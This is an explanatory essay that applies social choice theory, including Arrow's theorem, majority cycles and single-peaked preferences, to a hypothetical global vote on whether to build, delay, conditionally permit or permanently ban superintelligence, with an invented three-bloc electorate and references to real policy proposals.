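# Social choice problems in deciding whether to build, delay, conditionally permit or ban superintelligence

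## What are the four options, and what would choosing among them together involve?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Any design that reaches that level counts, whether a single model or thousands working together.

Several AI companies are trying to build it. Governments, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether anyone should, and their answers come down to roughly four:

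- Build: development of superintelligence may go ahead now, under ordinary regulation at most.
- Delay: development stops for a fixed term, after which the question comes up for decision again.
- Conditional: nobody may develop superintelligence until stated conditions hold, and then development may go ahead.
- Never: nobody may develop superintelligence, permanently.

If people or states had to choose one of these options together, the result would depend on what they want, but it could also depend on the voting method. Social choice theory is the study of how the method affects the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into collective decisions. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and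 it grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the American economist Kenneth Arrow's work.

No global vote on the four options has taken place, so what the theory implies about such a vote has to be inferred from theorems and from votes on other matters. In late November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. But according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development, not whether to build superintelligence.

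### The proposals behind the options

Each option has a real proposal or position near it, though none fits perfectly.

The best-known text on conditional permission is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI, launched in October 2025. According to Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the signatories want a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy ...". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, insisted that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

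A proposal to ban superintelligence reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently outlaw developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. It therefore combines a ban on superintelligence with something close to conditional permission for the systems just below it. It would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that stop superintelligence everywhere else.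 Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The proposal nearest to delay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", mainly by limiting computation. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone holding more than 16 top-end AI chips (H100 class, about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These limits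 would affect models well short of superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum.

The halt still fits awkwardly under delay, because it would last until the critical safety problems are solved, not until a set date. A pure delay would run for a fixed period, say ten years, and then the question would be reopened whether or not anyone had solved those problems. Both policies would stop the same laboratories immediately, but the distinction matters on a ballot because they are separate options and a voter can like one much more than the other.

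Donald Trump gave the clearest statement of the build option by a head of government in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, less than an hour after UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for its "responsible pacing".

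Trump used "super intelligence" in his speech as a new name for AI in general, arguing that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, also quotes him as saying that "we have to be careful". Trump was therefore setting out a position on AI as a whole. One can reasonably infer that his government would also let superintelligence in the strict sense go ahead, but this is only an inference.

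The proposals define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues use a stricter definition, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, uses a looser one. It covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The gap between matching and exceeding human abilities could be large in practice. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. If Brockman was right, the bill's ban might already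 cover a product on sale, while the prohibition in the Statement would not. A ballot would have to use one definition for all four options so that voters were comparing policies on the same thing.

It would also have to present the options as outcomes for the whole world, because a single country can build superintelligence but can't stop it from being built elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that a deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up. The main reason to treat the question as a collective one is that three of the four options are available only if nearly everyone goes along with them.

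### Rankings and one-against-one votes

A signature on a petition shows support for one proposal, but not what the signatory would settle for if that proposal failed. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Bengio spoke of what science must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Harari may well prefer a permanent ban to conditional permission and Bengio may not, though neither has published a ranking of the four options.

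A ranking, which lists all the options from best to worst, supplies the missing information. It has to be consistent, so a voter who ranks never above conditional, and conditional above delay, also ranks never above delay. Four options allow 24 rankings, but voters in the following example use only three. The electorate and its percentages are invented.

| | Build bloc (30%) | Never bloc (34%) | Conditional bloc (36%) |
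|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Build | Never | Conditional |
| Second | Never | Conditional | Delay |
| Third | Conditional | Delay | Build |
| Worst | Delay | Build | Never |

The never bloc fears superintelligence and ranks options lower the sooner or more easily they might allow development. The conditional bloc wants superintelligence eventually, would prefer to take some precautions first, and considers losing it for good the worst outcome.

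The build bloc's ranking looks stranger, since its second choice, a ban, is the opposite of its first. A government that is ahead in the race might rank the options this way. It wants to win, but if it can't, it would rather nobody ever had superintelligence than accept a halt whose end depends on a rival's lobbying or a committee's judgment. Whether many real voters or states think this way is an open question, and the answer matters a good deal.

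A one-against-one majority vote compares two options and ignores the rest. Each voter supports whichever of the two they rank higher, and the option with more support wins. In a vote between never and conditional, the build bloc and the never bloc both rank never higher. Their combined 64% outvotes the conditional bloc's 36%, so the never option wins.

Four options make six such pairs. An option that wins all three of its contests is a Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition also allows ties, but this seldom matters in a large electorate. A Condorcet winner has a strong claim to be the group's choice because no majority prefers any other single option to it.

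The most familiar way to vote instead has each person name a single favourite, and the option with the most votes wins. In the invented electorate, conditional comes first with 36%, ahead of never with 34% and build with 30%. Yet 64% of the same voters prefer never to conditional. The results differ because the first method counts only each voter's top choice, while the comparison between never and conditional uses how every voter ranks those two options.

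### Why two options are simple and three are not

Both of those procedures are aggregation rules, which take the rankings or votes of a fixed group and return a collective ranking or choice. The formal definition is broad enough to include dictatorship, where one person's vote decides the outcome, and weighted voting, where some votes count for more. The outcome also depends on who belongs to the group. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If a council of two decided by simple majority, every disagreement would be a tie.

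Even three people voting on two options have 6,561 possible voting rules to choose from. Their votes can combine in eight ways, and a rule assigns each combination one of three results (one option, the other, or a tie), so there are 3<sup>8</sup> possible rules.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four modest requirements. The rule must give an answer for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike (anonymity), and treat both options alike (neutrality). Finally, if some voters switch to an option that was winning or tied, that option must now win outright.

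No acceptable rule can let the smaller side win or tie. Suppose a rule did, so that among 100 people choosing between build and never, build would win or tie with 40 votes. If 20 people then switch from never to build, build leads 60 to 40, and by the last requirement it must win outright. But never now has the 40 votes that build had at the start, so a rule that treats voters alike and options alike must let never win or tie, which contradicts build winning outright. The same argument works whatever the exact numbers.

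Even with May's theorem, people can disagree about how to run a two-way vote. Someone who thinks that building too early is a far worse mistake than waiting too long might want build to need two thirds of the vote, with never as the default if it falls short. This rule deliberately violates neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such a tilt may sometimes be justified and compares it to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. But this dispute is about how strongly to favor one option. With two options there is only one comparison to make, so its result cannot conflict with any other.

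A third option adds more pairwise comparisons, and the majority results can be inconsistent with one another. Condorcet found the standard example in 1785. One third of a group ranks three options x, y, z, in that order. Another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Although each individual's ranking is consistent, the group's preferences form a majority cycle. The group has no Condorcet winner, because whichever option it adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

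Other voting rules have flaws too. Arrow proved that no method of combining two or more people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

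## What does Arrow's theorem say about a choice among four options?

Arrow's conditions apply to a rule that takes every voter's ranking and returns one collective ranking. X is the set of options (here build, delay, conditional and never), and the voters are numbered from 1 to n. x ≻<sub>i</sub> y means that voter i prefers x to y. x ≽ y means that the collective ranking puts x above y or level with it, and x ≻ y means that it puts x above y. A profile is a list of rankings, one per voter. Apart from small changes of notation, the conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

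- Unrestricted domain: the rule has to work for any combination of rankings, however odd. Formally, it returns a result for every possible profile.
- Complete and transitive collective ranking: the result has to order all the options from better to worse, possibly with ties. Formally, for all x, y and z in X, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. Formally, if x ≻<sub>i</sub> y for every i, then x ≻ y.
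- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Formally, if every voter has x and y in the same order in two profiles, then x ≽ y holds in both profiles or in neither.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter always prevails. Formally, there is no i such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x ≻<sub>i</sub> y implies x ≻ y.

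By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, with at least two. Arrow allowed voters to rank options as equal. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves the result for strict rankings and restates it as the claim that dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy both weak Pareto and independence.

Any four of the conditions are compatible. Majority voting between pairs of options meets all of them except transitivity. A treaty that fixed the ranking in advance (never, conditional, delay, build) and ignored the votes would fail only weak Pareto, and a treaty that let one named head of state decide would fail only non-dictatorship. The impossibility therefore doesn't come from one badly chosen condition, and anyone who wants a voting rule has to decide which condition to give up.

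### Why one voter ends up deciding everything

In the proof, a group of voters is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a short version that uses two lemmas, and the three-bloc example contains the pattern of rankings that version needs.

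The first lemma, which Grossi calls the contagion lemma, is that power over one pair of options spreads to all pairs. Suppose the build bloc can get build ranked above conditional when everyone outside the bloc wants the opposite. Suppose also that its members rank build first, then conditional, then never, while all other voters put conditional above both build and never. By assumption, the group ranking has build above conditional. Everyone prefers conditional to never, so by weak Pareto the group ranking has conditional above never, and by transitivity it has build above never. This argument doesn't depend on how outsiders rank build against never, so by independence the bloc gets build above never in every profile where its members want that. The same argument can replace the other option in the pair, and repeating it a few times covers all twelve ordered pairs of options.

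The second lemma is that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the build and conditional blocs, 66% of voters, are decisive together. Both prefer build to never, so the collective ranking puts build above never. The next step is to place conditional in that ranking.

If the group ranks build above conditional, only the build bloc shares that preference. If the group ranks conditional level with build or above it, it also ranks conditional above never, which only the conditional bloc prefers. In both cases one bloc has prevailed on one pair against all other voters, so by the contagion lemma it is decisive for every pair.

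The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the blocs, so we can repeat it on whichever bloc is now decisive. We split that bloc in two, give one part the build bloc's ranking and the other the conditional bloc's, and give everyone else the never bloc's. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a result for this profile too. Each round leaves a smaller decisive group, so with finitely many voters the process ends with one person, who is a dictator.

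If the delay option is removed, the rankings in that second step form the circular pattern that Condorcet found. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) bases its proof on this link. If a rule meets Arrow's other four conditions, then for some profile its collective preferences form a cycle, though some of the steps may be ties.

### What the common voting rules give up

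Most voting rules that use rankings violate the independence condition. The table shows the results of four of these rules for the invented electorate, with Borda scores given as points per 100 voters.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | Conditional 36, never 34, build 30, delay 0 |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first choices, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats | Never beats conditional 64–36 in the last round |
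| Borda count | Gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last | Conditional 206, never 162, build 126, delay 106 |
| Ranked pairs | Takes the one-against-one majorities from largest to smallest, keeping each unless it would complete a circle with those already kept | Conditional, delay, build, never |

If build is taken off the plurality ballot, its supporters vote for never, which then beats conditional 64–36, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Arrow's condition concerns changed rankings on the same ballot, but plurality violates that too in a slightly modified example. If build stays on the ballot and its supporters move it from first place to last, never takes the plurality lead from conditional, even though every voter still ranks those two in the same order.

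Plurality can also violate weak Pareto in its ranking below first place. If every voter ranked "never" first, the other three options would tie at zero votes, even if every voter preferred "conditional" to "delay".

Under instant runoff, never wins with or without build, so the method passes the test that plurality fails here, but it fails a different one. Suppose 3% of the electorate, all from the never bloc, move build from last place to first and change nothing else. First choices are now 36% for conditional, 33% for build and 31% for never. Delay has none and drops out first, followed by never, whose ballots pass to conditional, which beats build 67–33. Conditional now finishes ahead of never because some voters ranked build higher, even though 64% of the electorate still prefer never to conditional.

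The Borda count depends on how many places apart voters rank the options. If the conditional bloc moved a permanent ban from last place to second, the ban would rise from 162 points to 234. It would overtake conditional permission, which would stay at 206, even though the bloc would still prefer conditional permission to a ban.

Ranked pairs breaks independence in the same case as plurality. With the original rankings, it keeps the majorities for conditional over delay (100%), conditional over build and delay over build (70% each), and build over never (66%). It then discards the two 64% majorities for never because each would complete a circle. If the build bloc moves build to last place, no circle arises and never comes first.

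### Whether independence is worth having

Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. Bengt Hansson replied in 1973 that the example supports a different condition, since a death removes an option without changing anybody's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been said in the decades since to justify independence. The best practical argument for it may be Iain McLean's, that voters can easily manipulate rules that lack independence by misstating their rankings.

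Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives". In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would have required the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and mattered to them. A voter who ranks "never" just below "conditional" also seems to give different information from one who puts "delay" and "build" between them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a weaker condition that takes this difference into account. It requires the collective ranking of two options to stay the same only if every voter keeps the order of the two and the number of options between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition.

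Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, have a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on reading distances off a ballot. Leave delay out and take three voters. Two rank never, conditional, build, and the other ranks conditional, never, build. Never beats conditional by two to one, and it seems reasonable to rank never first. Now change the rankings to Condorcet's circular pattern:

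- Voter 1: never, conditional, build
- Voter 2: conditional, build, never
- Voter 3: build, never, conditional

"Never" still beats "conditional" by two to one, with the same voters on each side. But the three options are now in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and avoids circular rankings can't put any of them ahead. It has to stop ranking "never" above "conditional", which independence forbids. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) calls it a fallacy to assume that the same lead is always enough to defeat an option, and compares this to judging whether someone is tall without considering who else is in the room.

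This is a good reason to think independence is too strong a requirement, at least when majorities conflict, but it doesn't justify every violation. Plurality ranks conditional above never in the invented electorate because it ignores second choices, which has nothing to do with symmetry. Giving up independence also has a drawback in a vote on superintelligence, because the result between a permanent ban and a conditional one can depend on what people think of building now. Whoever decides whether build appears on the ballot then gains some power over the result among the other options.

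### One choice instead of a full ranking

The world needs to choose only one of the four options for superintelligence, so Arrow's requirement that the collective ranking be complete and transitive seems unnecessary.

A ranking is useful because it would show what to adopt instead if a permanent ban won and then proved impossible to enforce. Arrow later defended transitivity because it keeps the final choice from depending on the path by which a group reaches it. But something weaker than a full ranking might serve both purposes.

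One way to weaken Arrow's transitivity condition is to apply it only to strict preferences, not to ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is then an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some set of voters (just one, in a dictatorship) can impose any preference they all share, and each of them can stop the group from strictly preferring the opposite of what that voter wants.

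At the other extreme, every voter is an oligarch. In the three-bloc example, the only preference that all voters share is for conditional over delay, so the rule ranks conditional above delay and treats every other pair as tied. Build ties with both conditional and delay, even though conditional ranks above delay. The rule eliminates delay but does not choose among build, conditional and ban.

A small oligarchy would decide more often, but for the benefit of fewer people. Suppose the oligarchs were the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose. If one preferred to build and the other to delay, the two options would tie, whatever other countries preferred.

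A still weaker requirement, that strict preferences never form a cycle, also leads to vetoes. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that meet this requirement, satisfy independence, treat options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. Under such a rule, whenever voters are divided into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. If all its members prefer x to y, the collective ranking can't put y above x. With four options, at least one of the three blocs must have this power, and in a council of four members or fewer, at least one member must have it alone.

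If the rule also treats voters alike, the theorem implies that the group can rank one option above another only if more than three quarters of voters agree. If the electorate is divided into quarters, one of them must have a veto, and because the rule treats voters alike, every other quarter must have one too.

Requiring a majority of more than three quarters prevents circles among four options. A circle would have at most four steps, and fewer than a quarter of voters would disagree with each, so at least one voter would agree with every step. That voter's own ranking would then be circular, which is impossible. But the largest contested majority in the invented electorate is 70%, so this threshold again settles only that conditional permission beats delay. The default outcome would probably decide the rest.

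One could also drop collective preferences and require only that choices from different ballots be consistent. A natural requirement is that the winner on a long ballot should also win on any shorter ballot that includes it. Plurality violates this when conditional wins among all four options but loses to never once build is removed. According to *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022), even consistency requirements much weaker than Arrow's lead to similar impossibility theorems if the rule must also satisfy independence and unrestricted domain.

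Arrow's theorem does not apply to a rule that picks a winner from one fixed set of options and specifies nothing about other sets. Such a rule is still subject to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a related result about strategic voting.

### Rankings that nobody may hold

With 24 possible rankings, even three voters can produce 13,824 profiles, and unrestricted domain requires a voting rule to give a result for each. Often a rule doesn't need to do this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people are dividing a pie and each cares only about their own slice, so the rule needn't handle anyone who wants less. Perhaps few people would hold the build bloc's ranking either. If voters' rankings are similar enough in structure, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Single-peaked preferences are the best-known case.

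Arrow imposed the condition because people may have to choose a rule before they know what preferences it will combine. A treaty on superintelligence would likewise need a voting procedure before anyone knew how governments would rank the options ten or twenty years later.

Partial agreement doesn't necessarily help either, because Arrow's impossibility requires varied preferences over only three options. In the invented electorate, every voter ranks delay immediately below conditional permission, but the conflict among the other three options remains. Holliday and Kelley add that a constitution can't declare an election void whenever the ballots fail to meet some mathematical condition. Similar preferences could make trouble unlikely, but the voting rule would still have to cover cases where preferences weren't similar.

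A different objection applies to decisions that people make only once, as a decision to build superintelligence might be. Independence compares what a rule does in different profiles, only one of which is real. The economist Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes changed there would be "a new world and a new order", and that the new order would have no reason to resemble the old one. In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that use a single profile. They replaced independence with a requirement that if voters divide in the same way over two pairs of options, the group must rank both pairs in the same way.

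That requirement is easier to reject than independence. In the three-bloc example, the same voters prefer never to conditional and never to delay, so the requirement would force the group to treat the two comparisons alike, even though delay guarantees a second vote and conditional doesn't. Anyone who wants a higher bar for an irreversible option should also reject the requirement. Little's objection therefore has some force for a single vote on a known set of rankings, but less for the design of an institution that will vote repeatedly.

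### When unanimity misleads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case against weak Pareto, which looks like the safest of the five conditions. Two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement depends on conflicting predictions. Two governments could likewise both prefer building superintelligence to delaying it because each expects to reach it first. Their unanimity would be poor evidence that building was better for the pair of them.

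Dropping weak Pareto hardly helps. Yasusuke Murakami and Robert Wilson showed that if a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, and any option can beat any other in some profile, then the rule has either a dictator or an inverse dictator. An inverse dictator is a voter whose preferences the group always reverses.

### What people have at stake

Rankings also leave out how much the result matters to each voter. The conditional bloc puts never in last place, but its members might find that outcome mildly disappointing or lose everything they hope for. If each of them had twice as much at stake between never and conditional as each voter outside the bloc, and votes counted in proportion to stakes, conditional would beat never by 72 to 64. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that weighting votes by stakes in a choice between two options maximises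 total welfare.

Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people prefer one option to another. He thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. The measurements also have to be comparable between people.

It's hard to see how a global vote could compare voters' stakes. One voter may fear that superintelligence will kill their children, while another hopes it will cure them, and both have a reason to exaggerate if higher stakes give a vote more weight. Arrow's theorem shows that rankings carry too little information for a voting rule to meet his conditions. Voters could grade the options instead, a possibility Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview.

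### Impossible is different from arbitrary

Arrow's theorem shows that every voting rule goes wrong for at least one profile, but not how common such profiles are, and many profiles cause no problem. This is narrower than what the political scientist William Riker concluded from such results, which was that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. If 60% of voters ranked "never" first, it would win every one-against-one vote, and it would also win under plurality, instant runoff and ranked pairs. The Borda count could still choose another option. That matters for judging the Borda count, but it doesn't make the majority's preference meaningless.

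Some questions have clear answers even in the invented electorate, which was designed to cause difficulty. Everyone in it prefers conditional permission to delay, so any rule that respects unanimity ranks conditional permission higher. None of the four rules in the table chooses build. Their results differ only on whether the prohibition on superintelligence should be permanent or end once the stated conditions hold.

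## Could majorities prefer the four options in a circle?

Common voting rules split between conditional permission and a permanent ban in the invented electorate, partly because neither option can beat all the others. Build and delay can't either. These are the six one-against-one votes:

| Vote | Result | Blocs behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Build against never | Build wins 66–34 | Build, conditional |
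| Never against conditional | Never wins 64–36 | Build, never |
| Never against delay | Never wins 64–36 | Build, never |
| Conditional against delay | Conditional wins 100–0 | All three |
| Conditional against build | Conditional wins 70–30 | Never, conditional |
| Delay against build | Delay wins 70–30 | Never, conditional |

Every option loses to at least one other by majority vote, so there is no Condorcet winner. Build beats never, never beats conditional, and conditional beats build, so the majorities form a circle. All four options form a longer circle, in which build beats never, never beats conditional, conditional beats delay, and delay beats build. Delay is part of it even though no voter prefers delay to conditional permission. Each majority in the shorter circle is a different pair of blocs, so no voter needs to have inconsistent preferences.

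### Options on a line

Many political choices don't produce circles, because voters see the options as points on one line. With tax rates, for example, each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, which means that if y lies between x and z on the line, no voter ranks both x and z above y.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences can't produce a majority cycle. He also proved what is now called the median voter theorem, which says that with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite option is a Condorcet winner. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite options. This voter prefers their favourite to any option further right. Everyone whose favourite is the same or further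 left also prefers it, because the rival option is further from their own favourite in the same direction. Together these voters are a majority. The same argument works for a rival on the left.

The four options have a fairly natural order from most to least restrictive: never, conditional, delay, build. Conditional comes next to never because the conditions might never hold, whereas a delay guarantees a fresh decision. The never bloc fits this order because it likes options less the further they are from never. The conditional bloc also fits, since its support falls on both sides of its favourite. Only the build bloc doesn't fit. It would have to rank delay second, conditional third and never last, but it ranks never second, conditional third and delay last, so it prefers both extremes to the options between them.

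Suppose that bloc instead ranked build, conditional, delay, never. Conditional would then beat never 66–34, build 70–30 and delay 100–0. The new ranking isn't quite single-peaked, because the bloc prefers conditional to delay, which is closer to build. But everyone ranks delay below conditional, so delay can't beat it, and everyone's preferences among the other three options are single-peaked. The median voter belongs to the conditional bloc, with 34% of voters to the left and 30% to the right. Majorities could still prefer different sets of conditions in a circle.

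The whole build bloc wouldn't have to change its ranking. To beat conditional, the never option needs the never bloc's 34% plus more than 16 of the build bloc's 30 points. If half the build bloc adopted the new ranking, conditional would win 51–49 and the circle would disappear.

All three blocs contribute to the cycle, not just the build bloc. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general result, proved by Amartya Sen in 1966, that majority preferences are consistent if every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks in a particular place among the three, such as last. Among never, conditional and build, each option is first for one bloc, second for another and last for the third, so the example doesn't meet Sen's condition. It would meet the condition if any one of the blocs were removed.

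The other two blocs' lower choices matter just as much. If the conditional bloc preferred a permanent ban to building now, the ban would beat every other option head to head. If the ban bloc preferred building now to both delay and conditional permission, building now would beat every other option. The circle therefore requires build supporters to prefer a ban to delay or conditional permission, ban supporters to prefer delay or conditional permission to building now, and supporters of conditional permission to prefer building now to a permanent ban.

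### Can a half measure be worse than both extremes?

There is a well-known argument that a halt can be worse than no halt if some developers ignore it. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but one that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had already said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same fear among American laboratories and policymakers, who worry about losing the lead to China.

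People who want much stricter policies share some of this worry. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, calls a ban on new datacenters in the United States alone "unilateral disarmament" in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* *We're Not Ready* favours a global pause if everyone could agree to it, but is less sure that a partial pause would be good.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further by proposing that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland therefore ranks a worldwide halt above building, and building above a lasting halt by the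 United States alone.

These writers don't share the build bloc's ranking, which puts building first, because they prefer an effective worldwide halt to building. They also object to halts by one company or country, whereas the delay and conditional options on the ballot would apply to the whole world. To rank "never" above both of those options, a voter has to think that a worldwide halt does more harm if it might end than if it is permanent.

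One can build a case for preferring a permanent ban to a delay. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains the problem of "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, AI may advance in one large jump instead of gradually, with less chance to find mistakes in weaker systems. A permanent ban would avoid that jump. Nora Belrose, who argued in the same debate that an *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted intense and possibly violent conflict over when to lift a pause, a decision that a permanent ban doesn't require. A government that didn't trust its rivals might also fear that they would use a temporary halt to prepare in secret for the day it ended.

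But ranking a permanent ban above a temporary halt on these grounds is an inference from the arguments, and Belrose would almost certainly reject it. She thinks enforcing a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny and would get harder each year as hardware became cheaper. Both objections are stronger against a permanent ban. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one. Their arguments suggest ranking a permanent ban at or near the bottom, which removes the circle if enough supporters of building agree.

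Serious arguments therefore support parts of the build bloc's ranking, but no one clearly defends the whole ranking in public. A government leading the race might still hold this ranking, but it would have little reason to publish its second choice.

### Ban first, conditions second

The never bloc's first choice, a ban, is easier to find in published proposals. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, calls for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the United Kingdom ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states to join a global ban.

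That proposal treats an incomplete ban as a step forward, which suggests a preference for partial measures over building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests the same preference. It describes a short domestic pause as worthwhile if other countries' technology isn't yet a threat and the United States can use the pause as leverage for a global one. These positions are compatible with ControlAI's warning about disarmament, because a country with a small AI industry gives up little by going first, while the United States could lose its lead.

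It is less clear how many people who call for a ban want it to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. On a ballot with all four options, they might therefore rank the conditional option first. The permanent prohibition in the Sanders and Casar bill fits the never option better, though the bill doesn't indicate a second choice.

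dw2's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) compares four policies, which differ from the four options here: letting many organisations proceed carefully, restricting development to a single organisation, halting superintelligence until it is clearly safe, and halting all general improvements to AI. The blogger would begin by halting superintelligence, then halt all general improvements if the science of predicting what AI systems can do went badly, or let one organisation build if it went well. This is close to the conditional bloc's first choice, but the second choice depends on what researchers learn, which an ordinary ranked ballot cannot record.

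### Building now or giving up forever

The conditional bloc puts never last, below even immediate development. Bostrom offers the most explicit argument for that part of its ranking, using the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that building superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building now then gives people more expected years than never building if

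(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

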